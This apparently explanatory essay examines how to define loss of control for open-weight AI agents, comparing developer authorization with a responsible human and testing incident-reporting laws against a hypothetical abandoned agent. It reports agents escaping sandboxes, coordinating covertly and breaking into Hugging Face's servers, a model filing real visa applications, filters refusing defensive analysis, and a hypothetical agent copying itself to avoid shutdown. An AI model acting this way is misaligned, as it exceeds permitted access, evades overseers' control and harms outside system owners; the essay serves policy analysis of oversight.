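# When an open-weight AI agent counts as out of control: missing authorization or no responsible human

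## Open weights, persistent agents and the idea of a harm endpoint

In AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Anyone who plans for it, whether a company with a safety policy or a legislature with a reporting law, must decide which event counts. A common choice is the moment when a system operates without authorization from its developer, the organization that trained it. This works fairly well while the developer keeps the system on its own computers. It works much less well for open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, because the developer has no control over those copies and usually doesn't know they are running. The rival proposal is to look for a responsible human, meaning an identifiable person, or an organization acting through people, who knows the agent is running, can stop it and is accountable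 for what it does. The choice between them depends on how people run these models and what a definition of harm is for.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are set during training and determine what the model produces for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses "open-weight" for a model whose weights anyone can freely download. The developer doesn't have to release anything else. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

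Most people use a language model as a service. They send text to the company's computers and get a reply, while the weights stay on those computers. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), this arrangement lets a developer update the safety filters, revoke a customer's access, monitor usage, or shut the whole system down. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things for that copy.

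*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran as a service. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found the same problems in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and urged everyone to switch, but the old copies would have kept working.

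When a model is self-run, control passes to the operator and the host. The operator, whoever starts an agent and chooses its goals and permissions, sees the model's inputs and outputs and can shut it down or alter it. Altering it takes little effort. Filters outside the model are trivial to disable, as Casper and colleagues point out, and further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo protections that researchers have built into the weights themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The host, whoever owns or rents out the computers, can cut the machine off but usually sees little more than a customer account and processor activity.

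*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of visibility among the risks of open release: developers cannot monitor deployments, notice patterns of abuse or trace an instance of misuse to its source. It adds that a company can open a closed model later but can never reverse that decision. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself, which makes the admission somewhat more credible.

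With a hosted model, one company can authorize what the model does, monitor it and shut it down, so a definition can refer to that company's authorization as shorthand for all three. Open release separates these powers. Nobody can reverse the spread of the weights, but somebody with access to the machine running a particular agent can still stop that agent.

### From a model to an agent that keeps running

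A model does nothing between requests. A programmer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and a description of the current situation, carries out the action the model selects, reports the result and starts again. The model acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email client or a command line. A persistent agent, which runs for days or longer without a prompt for each step, also needs a memory that lasts between sessions and a timer that starts the loop when no person does. To do much in the world, it also needs credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and eventually money.

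Shapira, Wendler and colleagues built agents of this sort in February 2026 and described them in *Agents of Chaos*. They used OpenClaw, a freely available program that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging. Four of the six agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus, a closed model from Anthropic. Each agent ran around the clock on its own rented virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. It had email, a chat server and unrestricted use of the command line. Text files held its persona, operating instructions and memories, and the agent could rewrite all of them. Every 30 minutes a "heartbeat" prompted the model to work through a checklist, and scheduled jobs could also start it at set times.

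The agents made little use of this freedom. Humans initiated most of their actions, and even an agent instructed to act on its own tended to ask for detailed directions. An agent told to check its email and reply when appropriate needed several days of correction. At first it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had specified when to stop. The agents ran early-2026 models on early software, so these results are weak evidence about newer agents, but the email episode shows more durably that an agent can keep running while doing its task badly.

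*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, also deliberately separates an agent's autonomy from its abilities. It treats autonomy as a design decision about how far an agent may operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels range from the user doing the planning and calling on the agent for help to the user only observing. One of its examples is an agent that can do very little, because its only tool is a calculator, but is highly autonomous, because it works continuously in the background with no supervision.

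Suppose a freelance translator rents a server that can run a modest open-weight model, downloads the weights and sets up an agent to handle the routine side of her business. The agent reads incoming email, translates the attached documents, sends invoices and keeps its records in files on the server. It has the password to a mailbox and access to a payment account, from which it pays the hosting bill each month. A timer starts it every half hour, and she looks over the accounts once a week. She is the operator, the hosting company is the host, and the developer is the firm that published the weights, which does not know of her. Her setup is lawful and, apart from the payment account, goes no further than what Shapira and colleagues ran in their laboratory. The payment account takes the agent some way toward what researchers call a self-sovereign agent, one that pays for and maintains its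 own operation with no continuing human participation.

### How capable the downloadable models are

The translation agent needs only modest abilities. How much trouble a more ambitious agent could cause depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and in late 2026 they trail by months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a composite index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, which Amazon had released two days before, scored 323 and lagged by 177 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored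 368. The comparison excludes models that companies have not released, so open-weight models are probably further behind the true frontier. Mozilla estimated a similar lag, about 4.4 months, from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

A single index hides a good deal of variation, as the results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo make plain.

| Test (higher is better) | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
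| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Amazon's internal software engineering tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's internal set of very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |

Both open models beat Opus on the public test but fall well behind it on tasks that Amazon keeps out of its training data. On very long tasks, which are the most relevant to persistent agents, Opus scores about three times as high as Ergo. Ergo's lead over Kimi on the internal tests deserves some caution because Amazon wrote them. The gap to Opus is easier to believe, since Amazon had no reason to exaggerate it. Ergo still beat the previous generation of closed models on the long tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.7.

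The lag looks somewhat longer for hacking skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that result in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23, twelve days before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the gap may have changed since.

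Hardware is a more practical limit than any of these lags. Tse and colleagues note that serving the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so for now only well-resourced users can run the most capable ones. A freelancer can still run a smaller model on one rented server.

### What a harm endpoint does

A threat model describes what could go wrong, by what steps and through whose actions. Its harm endpoint is the event that counts as the harm to prevent, measure or report. Safeguards are meant to prevent that event, and tests are meant to measure how close a system comes to it. If a law adopts the endpoint, its occurrence can start the deadline for a required report. Two regulators who use different endpoints can look at the same agent at the same time and disagree about whether the harm has occurred.

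*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from safety-critical industries that begins by separating losses from hazards. Losses are the real-world outcomes that people want to prevent, such as deaths or economic collapse. Hazards are states of the system that can lead to losses. On the more common view the paper describes, loss of control creates a hazardous state, and any harm comes later. The paper also records a different position, that losing control of an AI is itself a psychological harm, to be prevented regardless of its other consequences. That position is hard to apply to an agent everyone has forgotten about, since nobody is around to feel the loss of control.

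Timing is a better reason for an early endpoint. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out that loss of control is fully observable only once people can no longer reliably contain the system or shut it down. By then it may be too late to restore control or prevent irreversible damage. Laws against drunk driving follow similar reasoning, making it an offense to drive drunk even if no crash occurs.

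Strictly, this is an argument for acting early, and one can act early on a hazard while keeping the word "harm" for the damage. In practice the label still matters, because reporting duties and incident counts depend on which event is called the harm. But an early endpoint will include cases where no damage ever follows, so its wording matters more than that of an endpoint such as "ten people died".

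Existing definitions of loss of control differ in how severe an event must be to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts that definition because it excludes everything short of catastrophe. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and observes that a chatbot getting around one of its own guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event.

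The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett and colleagues quote, refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Taken literally, this describes every open-weight model from the day of its release, since nobody can shut down all the copies. The drafters presumably did not mean this, and their wording fits a model that is kept in one place.

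Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. Z.AI has a commercial interest in their conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. It concerns how likely loss of control is. Recognizing loss of control in an agent running on downloaded weights is a separate problem, and the loss of developer visibility that they describe makes it harder.

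### The operator who disappears

Suppose the translator dies, or moves abroad and loses interest, without having told anyone about the server. The payment account still has money, and the timer still starts the agent every half hour. Customers send documents, the agent translates them and sends invoices, and some customers pay. On the first of each month, the agent pays the host.

It is hard to name anyone whose permission the agent has exceeded. The developer published the weights for people to use. The host receives its payments on time. The translator told the agent to do what it is doing and never withdrew the instruction. These are different kinds of permission, but none has obviously lapsed. If the endpoint is operation without authorization, the agent did not reach it when she disappeared and has not reached it since.

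Yet if the agent starts mistranslating contracts, or an outsider persuades it to send fraudulent invoices, complaints will go to a mailbox that only the agent reads. Shapira and colleagues define an agent's owner as the person who first configured it, holds administrative control over it and retains the authority to change or revoke its permissions. The translator first configured this agent, but she has not met the other two conditions since she left. The host could shut the agent down in a minute but has no reason to check on it. Is this agent out of control, and if so, since when?

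## Working out whose authorization counts

Whether the vanished translator's agent is operating without authorization depends on whose authorization is meant. Four parties each permit part of what an agent does. The developer lets people copy, run and modify the weights. The operator lets the agent pursue a task. The host lets the operator use its computers. The owner of any system the agent acts on, such as a mailbox, a website or a payment account, lets the agent in or keeps it out. An agent can have three of these permissions and lack the fourth, so calling it "unauthorized" does not identify which one is missing.

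### Who gives each permission and how they take it back

The developer of an open-weight model gives permission to everyone through a license that it publishes with the weights. It can later stop offering the download or attach stricter terms to its next model, but neither step affects the copies people already have.

The developer's real decision comes before release. Z.ai temporarily withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and published them on August 25, 2026. By September 2, compressed versions made by outsiders had been downloaded 74,544 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis on an Italian IT company's site, so it was already too late for Z.ai to withdraw the model.

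An operator gives an agent permission through both instructions and credentials, and these often don't match. The translator told her agent to pay the hosting bill, and her permission covers only that, even though the payment account would let it buy other things. She can withdraw the permission by changing the instructions, revoking the passwords or stopping the program, even though the weights are public. But no developer can also stop the agent, as one could with a hosted model, so her disappearance matters more.

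A host gives a customer permission through a contract, which the host can often end quickly. Databricks, a cloud company that runs Kimi models for its customers, reserves the right to suspend or terminate a customer's access immediately. Hosts also add their own rules. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, which covers other companies' models on Amazon's cloud, refers customers to Amazon's service terms as well as to the model seller's license. But because the weights are public, a customer who loses access at one company can look for the same model at a competitor, or run it on a rented server, as the translator did. If the server's owner objects, the operator can copy the files to another server.

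A system's owner gives permission by opening an account for someone or publishing material for anyone to use, and withdraws it by closing the account or blocking the connection. The translator's agent depends on several such owners, including her email provider and the payment company. They can lock the agent out without knowing which model it runs on or whether the weights are public.

### What the licenses restrict

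Several current open-weight licenses limit what a large company may earn from a model much more tightly than what an agent may do with it. The simplest, the MIT license, lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the work, as long as copies carry the copyright notice. Z.ai chose it for GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3. People had downloaded Flash 441,348 times by September 2, nearly five times as often as the full model.

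According to noze, the license for the full GLM-5.3 copies the MIT text almost word for word and adds one condition. A business that gives outsiders direct access to the model, and whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. Of the licenses discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring the developer's approval on safety grounds before someone can operate the model, but the condition applies only to very large companies.

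The license for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the forerunner of K3.1 Pro, also starts from the MIT wording, but adds that use must comply with applicable laws. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months, and very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese business article on why model makers no longer want everyone to use their models for free, shows that the revenue rule is meant to give Moonshot a share of the big platforms' income. A cloud giant that has just begun to offer K3 may need an agreement at once, while a startup that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models does not need one.

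Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), by contrast, restricts conduct. It forbids, for example, generating fake reviews or failing to tell end users about a system's known dangers. Meta also withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies based there. Terms like these cannot meet the standard definition of open source, whose ten points Mozilla lists, because it rules out discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavor. Llama 4 is old by now, and according to Baseten, a company that hosts models, Meta released its newer Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, another permissive license.

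| Model | License | Main restrictions | Would the translator's agent comply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Copies must keep the copyright notice | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | MIT text with one added condition | Security review for model-hosting businesses with group revenue above $10 billion | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | MIT text with several added conditions | Use must obey the law; separate agreement for model-hosting businesses with group revenue above $20 million | Yes, as long as she and the agent break no law |
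| Llama 4 | Meta's own license and use policy | Forbidden uses; no multimodal rights for people domiciled in the EU | Not if she lives in the EU |

A harm endpoint based on the developer's authorization would depend on all these differences, though none of them affects whether anyone can direct or stop the agent. Suppose the agent emails one customer's medical records to another and breaks a privacy law. That breaches the license if the agent runs on Kimi K3, but it breaches none of Z.ai's terms if the agent runs on GLM-5.3-Flash. If the translator lives in Lisbon and downloaded a multimodal Llama 4 model, her agent has never had Meta's permission, however closely she watches it. Huxiu reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, banned all commercial use of its M2.7 model and then put only a revenue threshold on its successor, M3. The translator's business would therefore have been in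 breach on M2.7, and upgrading to M3 would have ended the breach.

### What a breach lets the developer do

A license is a legal permission, so a copyright holder has no good claim against people who follow its terms. But in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 dispute over model railroad software, a US appeals court held that violating a condition of an open-source license can be copyright infringement and not just breach of contract. Infringement gives the holder stronger remedies, including a better chance of a court order to stop the violation. Moonshot AI makes its permission "subject to the following conditions", which would help it argue that breaking one is infringement.

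Whether copyright protects weights at all is less certain, since a training process sets the numbers rather than a human author. A developer without copyright would have to show that the user had agreed to a contract. Meta's policy would help Meta do this, because it treats any access to or use of Llama 4 as agreement. The license that NVIDIA (2026) published in April for its open models has a similar clause.

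A few licenses end automatically in certain circumstances. Under MiniMax's license for an older model, users lose their rights on the day they sue anyone over a claim that the model infringes their intellectual property. Kimi K3's license has no termination clause. Even when a license ends, the model can keep running, because nothing in the weights checks whether the license is still valid.

Suppose Moonshot learned that a swindler's agent was running on Kimi K3. To stop it through the courts, Moonshot would have to identify the operator, sue in a court with jurisdiction over that person, win an order and rely on the swindler to obey it. A complaint to the hosting company might work faster. Either way, someone other than Moonshot has to stop the agent. If the operator has vanished, as the translator has, a court order against her would accomplish nothing, and only the host would be left to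 stop the agent.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Authorization is much simpler to work out when one company is developer, operator and host at once, as OpenAI was in July 2026. It was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet and separate from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got onto the internet anyway, left one another messages on an improvised board and looked for the test's answers in other companies' systems. That search took them into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for download. A research model that OpenAI had never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model, played a smaller part.

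METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, sent three investigators to OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and July 13. They left more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later took part in the attack, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary by the Argentine military engineering school FIE UNDEF. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which cites the company's technical report.

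Most of the dates below come from OpenAI. Axios reported the June 27 alert, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the dates of the first recorded action and of Hugging Face's cutoff.

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves the first note on the message board |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices board activity and forbidden internet access |
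| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident, and its repairs happen to wipe the board |
| July 8 | Agents have rebuilt the board |
| July 9 | First recorded action of the campaign against outside systems |
| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
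| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity, and the company begins stopping the test runs |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses that its models were responsible |

People used the word "unauthorized" for several parts of this incident. OpenAI applied it to the agents' communication, which broke OpenAI's own rules for the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) uses it for access to datasets and credentials, which lacked Hugging Face's permission. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), which announced a subpoena, refers to "unauthorized access to several computer networks", meaning access without the owners' permission. All three uses are correct, and in this case they all trace back to OpenAI.

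The agents also referred to authorization in their reasoning, part of which OpenAI published. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. Another had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" on the board, which it took as authorization. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had agreed to anything. Permission has to come from someone entitled to give it, and another agent in the same test had no right to open Hugging Face's servers to anyone. Some agents refused to take part.

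"Unauthorized by the developer" had a clear meaning here because OpenAI had set the limits itself, and it could enforce them. It stopped the runs and later, according to an update to its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026), deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred its researchers from using it.

Staff could have stopped the evaluation on June 27, but they let it continue because they didn't understand the alert. Hugging Face had no power over the agents, but it shut them out of its systems six days before OpenAI began stopping the runs. During those six days, the agents turned to OpenAI's own networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. The agents were rogue because they broke the limits set by the company entitled to direct them, but they had an owner throughout.

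On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Criminal liability is harder to establish. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who pointed out that the offense is knowingly hacking a site, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. The lack of permission from a system's owner can therefore establish that an intrusion happened without settling who is guilty of it.

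### The same agents on a stranger's server

Suppose instead that OpenAI had published the research model's weights and a stranger had run the same test on a rented server, with the same result. A case like this is plausible, since OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

| Whose permission | In July 2026 | With public weights on a stranger's server |
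| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's, to run the model | OpenAI allowed internal use only and could lock the weights away | The license allows anyone to run it; OpenAI can at most go to court |
| Operator's, to pursue the task | OpenAI allowed attacks on test targets and could stop the runs | The stranger sets the limits and can stop the runs |
| Host's, to use the computers | OpenAI controlled the computers | The hosting company can shut the server down |
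| System owner's, to enter its systems | Hugging Face had given none and cut off access | Hugging Face has given none and can cut off access |

Only Hugging Face's position stays the same. If OpenAI had released the weights under the MIT license, running the model would have been licensed throughout, so an endpoint that required a lack of developer authorization would not count the break-in to 41 servers. The break-in would probably have breached a license like Kimi K3's because it was illegal. OpenAI could then sue the stranger, long after Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion.

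If the stranger told the agents to stay inside the sandbox, they went rogue just as OpenAI's did. If the stranger told them to break into Hugging Face, they had their operator's permission for everything they did, and the case is an ordinary crime committed with a new tool. Hugging Face could not easily have used its own records to tell which had happened. Its staff had analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events by July 16 and still didn't know whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI's internal investigation answered that question within days. If the agents had run on a stranger's server, there would have been no such investigation unless the stranger or the host had started one.

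The same disclosure also gives a good reason not to treat a developer's absence as harmful in itself. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack with hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. So the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own servers. Z.ai did not approve or supervise the work and could not have stopped it, but Hugging Face could have at any time, and the attack data never left its systems.

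### Filling in the blanks

Anyone who writes "unauthorized" into a definition, or has to apply one that contains the word, can make it precise in four steps.

1. Name the party whose permission matters. If there are several, treat each one separately, because their answers may differ.
2. Name the act that the party permits. Running a model, pursuing a task, using a server and reading a mailbox are different acts, and permission for one doesn't carry over to the others.
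3. State the limits, and take them from the license, the instructions or the contract. What a password happens to open is not a limit that anyone chose.
4. State how the party can withdraw its permission, and whether anyone is in a position to do so now. A lawsuit against a person nobody can find should not count as a working means of withdrawal.

Suppose the translator's agent runs on a model under the MIT license and is still running two months after she left. The developer permits anyone to run the model for any purpose and cannot withdraw that permission. The hosting company permits the use of one server while someone pays the bill, and can shut it down if it has grounds to. The email provider and the payment company permit the use of accounts in her name, and can close them. The translator permitted the agent to translate, send invoices and pay the host, with no end date. She could withdraw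 that permission in a minute if she came back, but nobody else knows she gave it.

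## Checking what laws and bills already count as an incident

Legislators have had to settle the same questions. California and New York have laws that require AI developers to report dangerous incidents, two bills in Congress would do so nationally, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice for companies. All of them cover something like loss of control. Their drafters don't seem to have considered an abandoned agent, so the translator's case is a good test of the wording.

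### What each text counts

Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" is not by itself a reportable incident. The phrase is part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Evading control is one of three ways the model might do so. The other two are giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

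Developers must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or steals a model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

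Only the fourth item can happen without a victim. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July injured nobody, so the break-in was not a reportable loss of control under SB 53. OpenAI had to report it to California only if the agents had also deceived the company in the way the fourth item describes, and whether they did is arguable.

New York began with a broader definition. The New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025), which the legislature passed that June, counted a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident. It also counted "unauthorized use", the escape of a model's weights and the critical failure of a control. The event had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but nobody had to be hurt. The act did not specify whose authorization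 was required. If it was the developer's, "unauthorized use" could never apply to a model under the MIT license.

In March 2026 an amendment, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that version and replaced it with California's definitions almost word for word, including the injury requirement. The amendment removed both phrases quoted above.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also borrows heavily from California's law, but it lists "loss of control of such model" without requiring an injury. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly qualify. But neither the bill nor the two state laws define loss of control. The omission matters less in California, where someone must have been injured for an event to count. Under the House bill, whether a loss of control must be reported depends entirely on how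 the phrase is read. If it were read as broadly as in *Signals in the Noise*, developers would be filing reports constantly.

The other federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), describes behavior instead of using the phrase. A developer would have to report signs that a model is attempting, successfully or not, to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, resist shutdown, or otherwise "undermine the ability of human operators to reliably control the model". The bill also covers close calls in which luck, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented serious harm.

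The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the broadest description of loss of control, but treats it as a risk companies must assess, not an event they must report. Companies must report "serious incidents", which the EU's AI Act defines mainly by harm such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure.

In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two US security agencies added voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the guidance's "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was supposed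 to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. That looks like a control incident under the guidance, but it isn't a reportable loss of control in California because nobody was hurt.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What counts as losing control | Must someone be hurt? | Deadline for reporting |
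| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | "Loss of control", undefined | Yes | 15 days |
| RAISE, 2025 version (New York) | Repealed | Behavior no user requested; unauthorized use | No, but it must show increased risk | 72 hours |
| RAISE, as amended (New York) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | "Loss of control", undefined | Yes | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill | "Loss of control", undefined | No | 72 hours |
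| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal) | Bill | Attempts to evade oversight, resist shutdown or undermine operators' control | No | 7 days |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use | Humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | For most reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| October guidance (federal) | Voluntary | Uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls | No | None binding |

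The effective date for New York comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. A member of the House introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed on July 23 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems, prompted by the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley,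 *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Whether an abandoned agent has evaded anyone

Most of these texts (both state laws and the FRONTIER Act) cover only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The translator's agent runs on a modest open-weight model that almost certainly took far fewer, so they would not cover it. To test the rest of the wording, suppose the translator had rented a much larger machine and used an open-weight model above that threshold.

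The translator has vanished, and her agent is still translating, invoicing and paying the host. The natural reading of SB 53 is that the agent has not evaded the control of its developer or user. Evading is something a model does, and the wording of the definition supports this, since it covers an incident "involving a frontier model doing any of the following". The agent has done nothing to escape. The developer gave up control when it published the weights, and the translator gave it up when she left.

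A lawyer could argue that abandoning an AI agent counts as "loss of control" even though it isn't evasion. A driver who climbs out of a moving car, for example, has lost control of it. The California legislature also used "evading the control" in one definition and "loss of control" in the next, and courts usually assume that different phrases in the same statute mean different things.

The legislature's findings, however, support a narrower reading. They mention catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Loss of control is presumably the malfunction in that list, and an agent that does exactly what its operator told it is not malfunctioning. On balance, the narrower reading seems right, though no court has had to decide.

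Even on the wider reading, California would require an injury caused by the loss of control. Suppose the agent mistranslates the dosage on a medicine leaflet and a patient is poisoned. The translator only looked over the accounts once a week, so she might well have missed the error even if she had still been around. That would make it hard to show that her disappearance caused the injury.

The phrase about conduct with no meaningful human oversight fits the abandoned agent best, and it does not require the model to escape from anyone. If an outsider persuades the agent to send fraudulent invoices, that is theft by false pretense, which SB 53 names explicitly, and no human is overseeing it. But SB 53 would cover this only if the invoices added up to more than a billion dollars. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same phrase and the same threshold. Both texts therefore treat the absence of a human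 as part of what makes an AI system dangerous, but only when describing catastrophes.

In a third version of the case, the host announces that it will close the server, and the agent copies itself to another company's machine to keep going. The agent has evaded the host's control in any ordinary sense, but California's phrase covers only evading the control of the developer or the user.

| Text, assuming it covers the model | The agent keeps translating | An outsider persuades it to send false invoices | It moves to another server to avoid being closed down |
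| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE | No | No, because nobody is injured | No, because nobody is injured |
| RAISE, 2025 version | No, because a user requested it | Probably not, because the outsider may count as a user | Yes, if it shows an increased risk of critical harm |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably not, but "loss of control" is undefined | Unclear, for the same reason | Probably |
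| AI Incident Reporting Act | No | Probably not | Yes, as resistance to shutdown |
| EU code's description of loss of control | No, because the host can shut it down | No, for the same reason | Yes, if nobody can now find and stop it |
| October guidance | No, because it follows its instructions | No, because an adversary directed it | Unclear, because the operator set no rule against moving |

As the first column shows, an agent that keeps following its instructions with no responsible human is not a reportable incident under any of these texts, except possibly the FRONTIER Act. The October guidance covers training and evaluation, so it would not apply to a working business agent in any case.

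The guidance covers the outsider's fraud little better, because it deliberately excludes actions that an adversary directs, such as those that follow a prompt injection, a message crafted to make an agent disobey its operator. Hoefer defends the exclusion, arguing that a person making a system misbehave is very different from a system misbehaving by itself. The distinction makes sense for learning how models fail, but it matters less for the translator's customers, who receive false invoices either way and have nobody to complain to.

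### Models below the compute line

According to the California legislature's findings, the threshold of 10^26 operations is meant to single out the most capable models without burdening smaller companies. Training compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a proxy for capability, and recent evidence suggests it is becoming a poor one.

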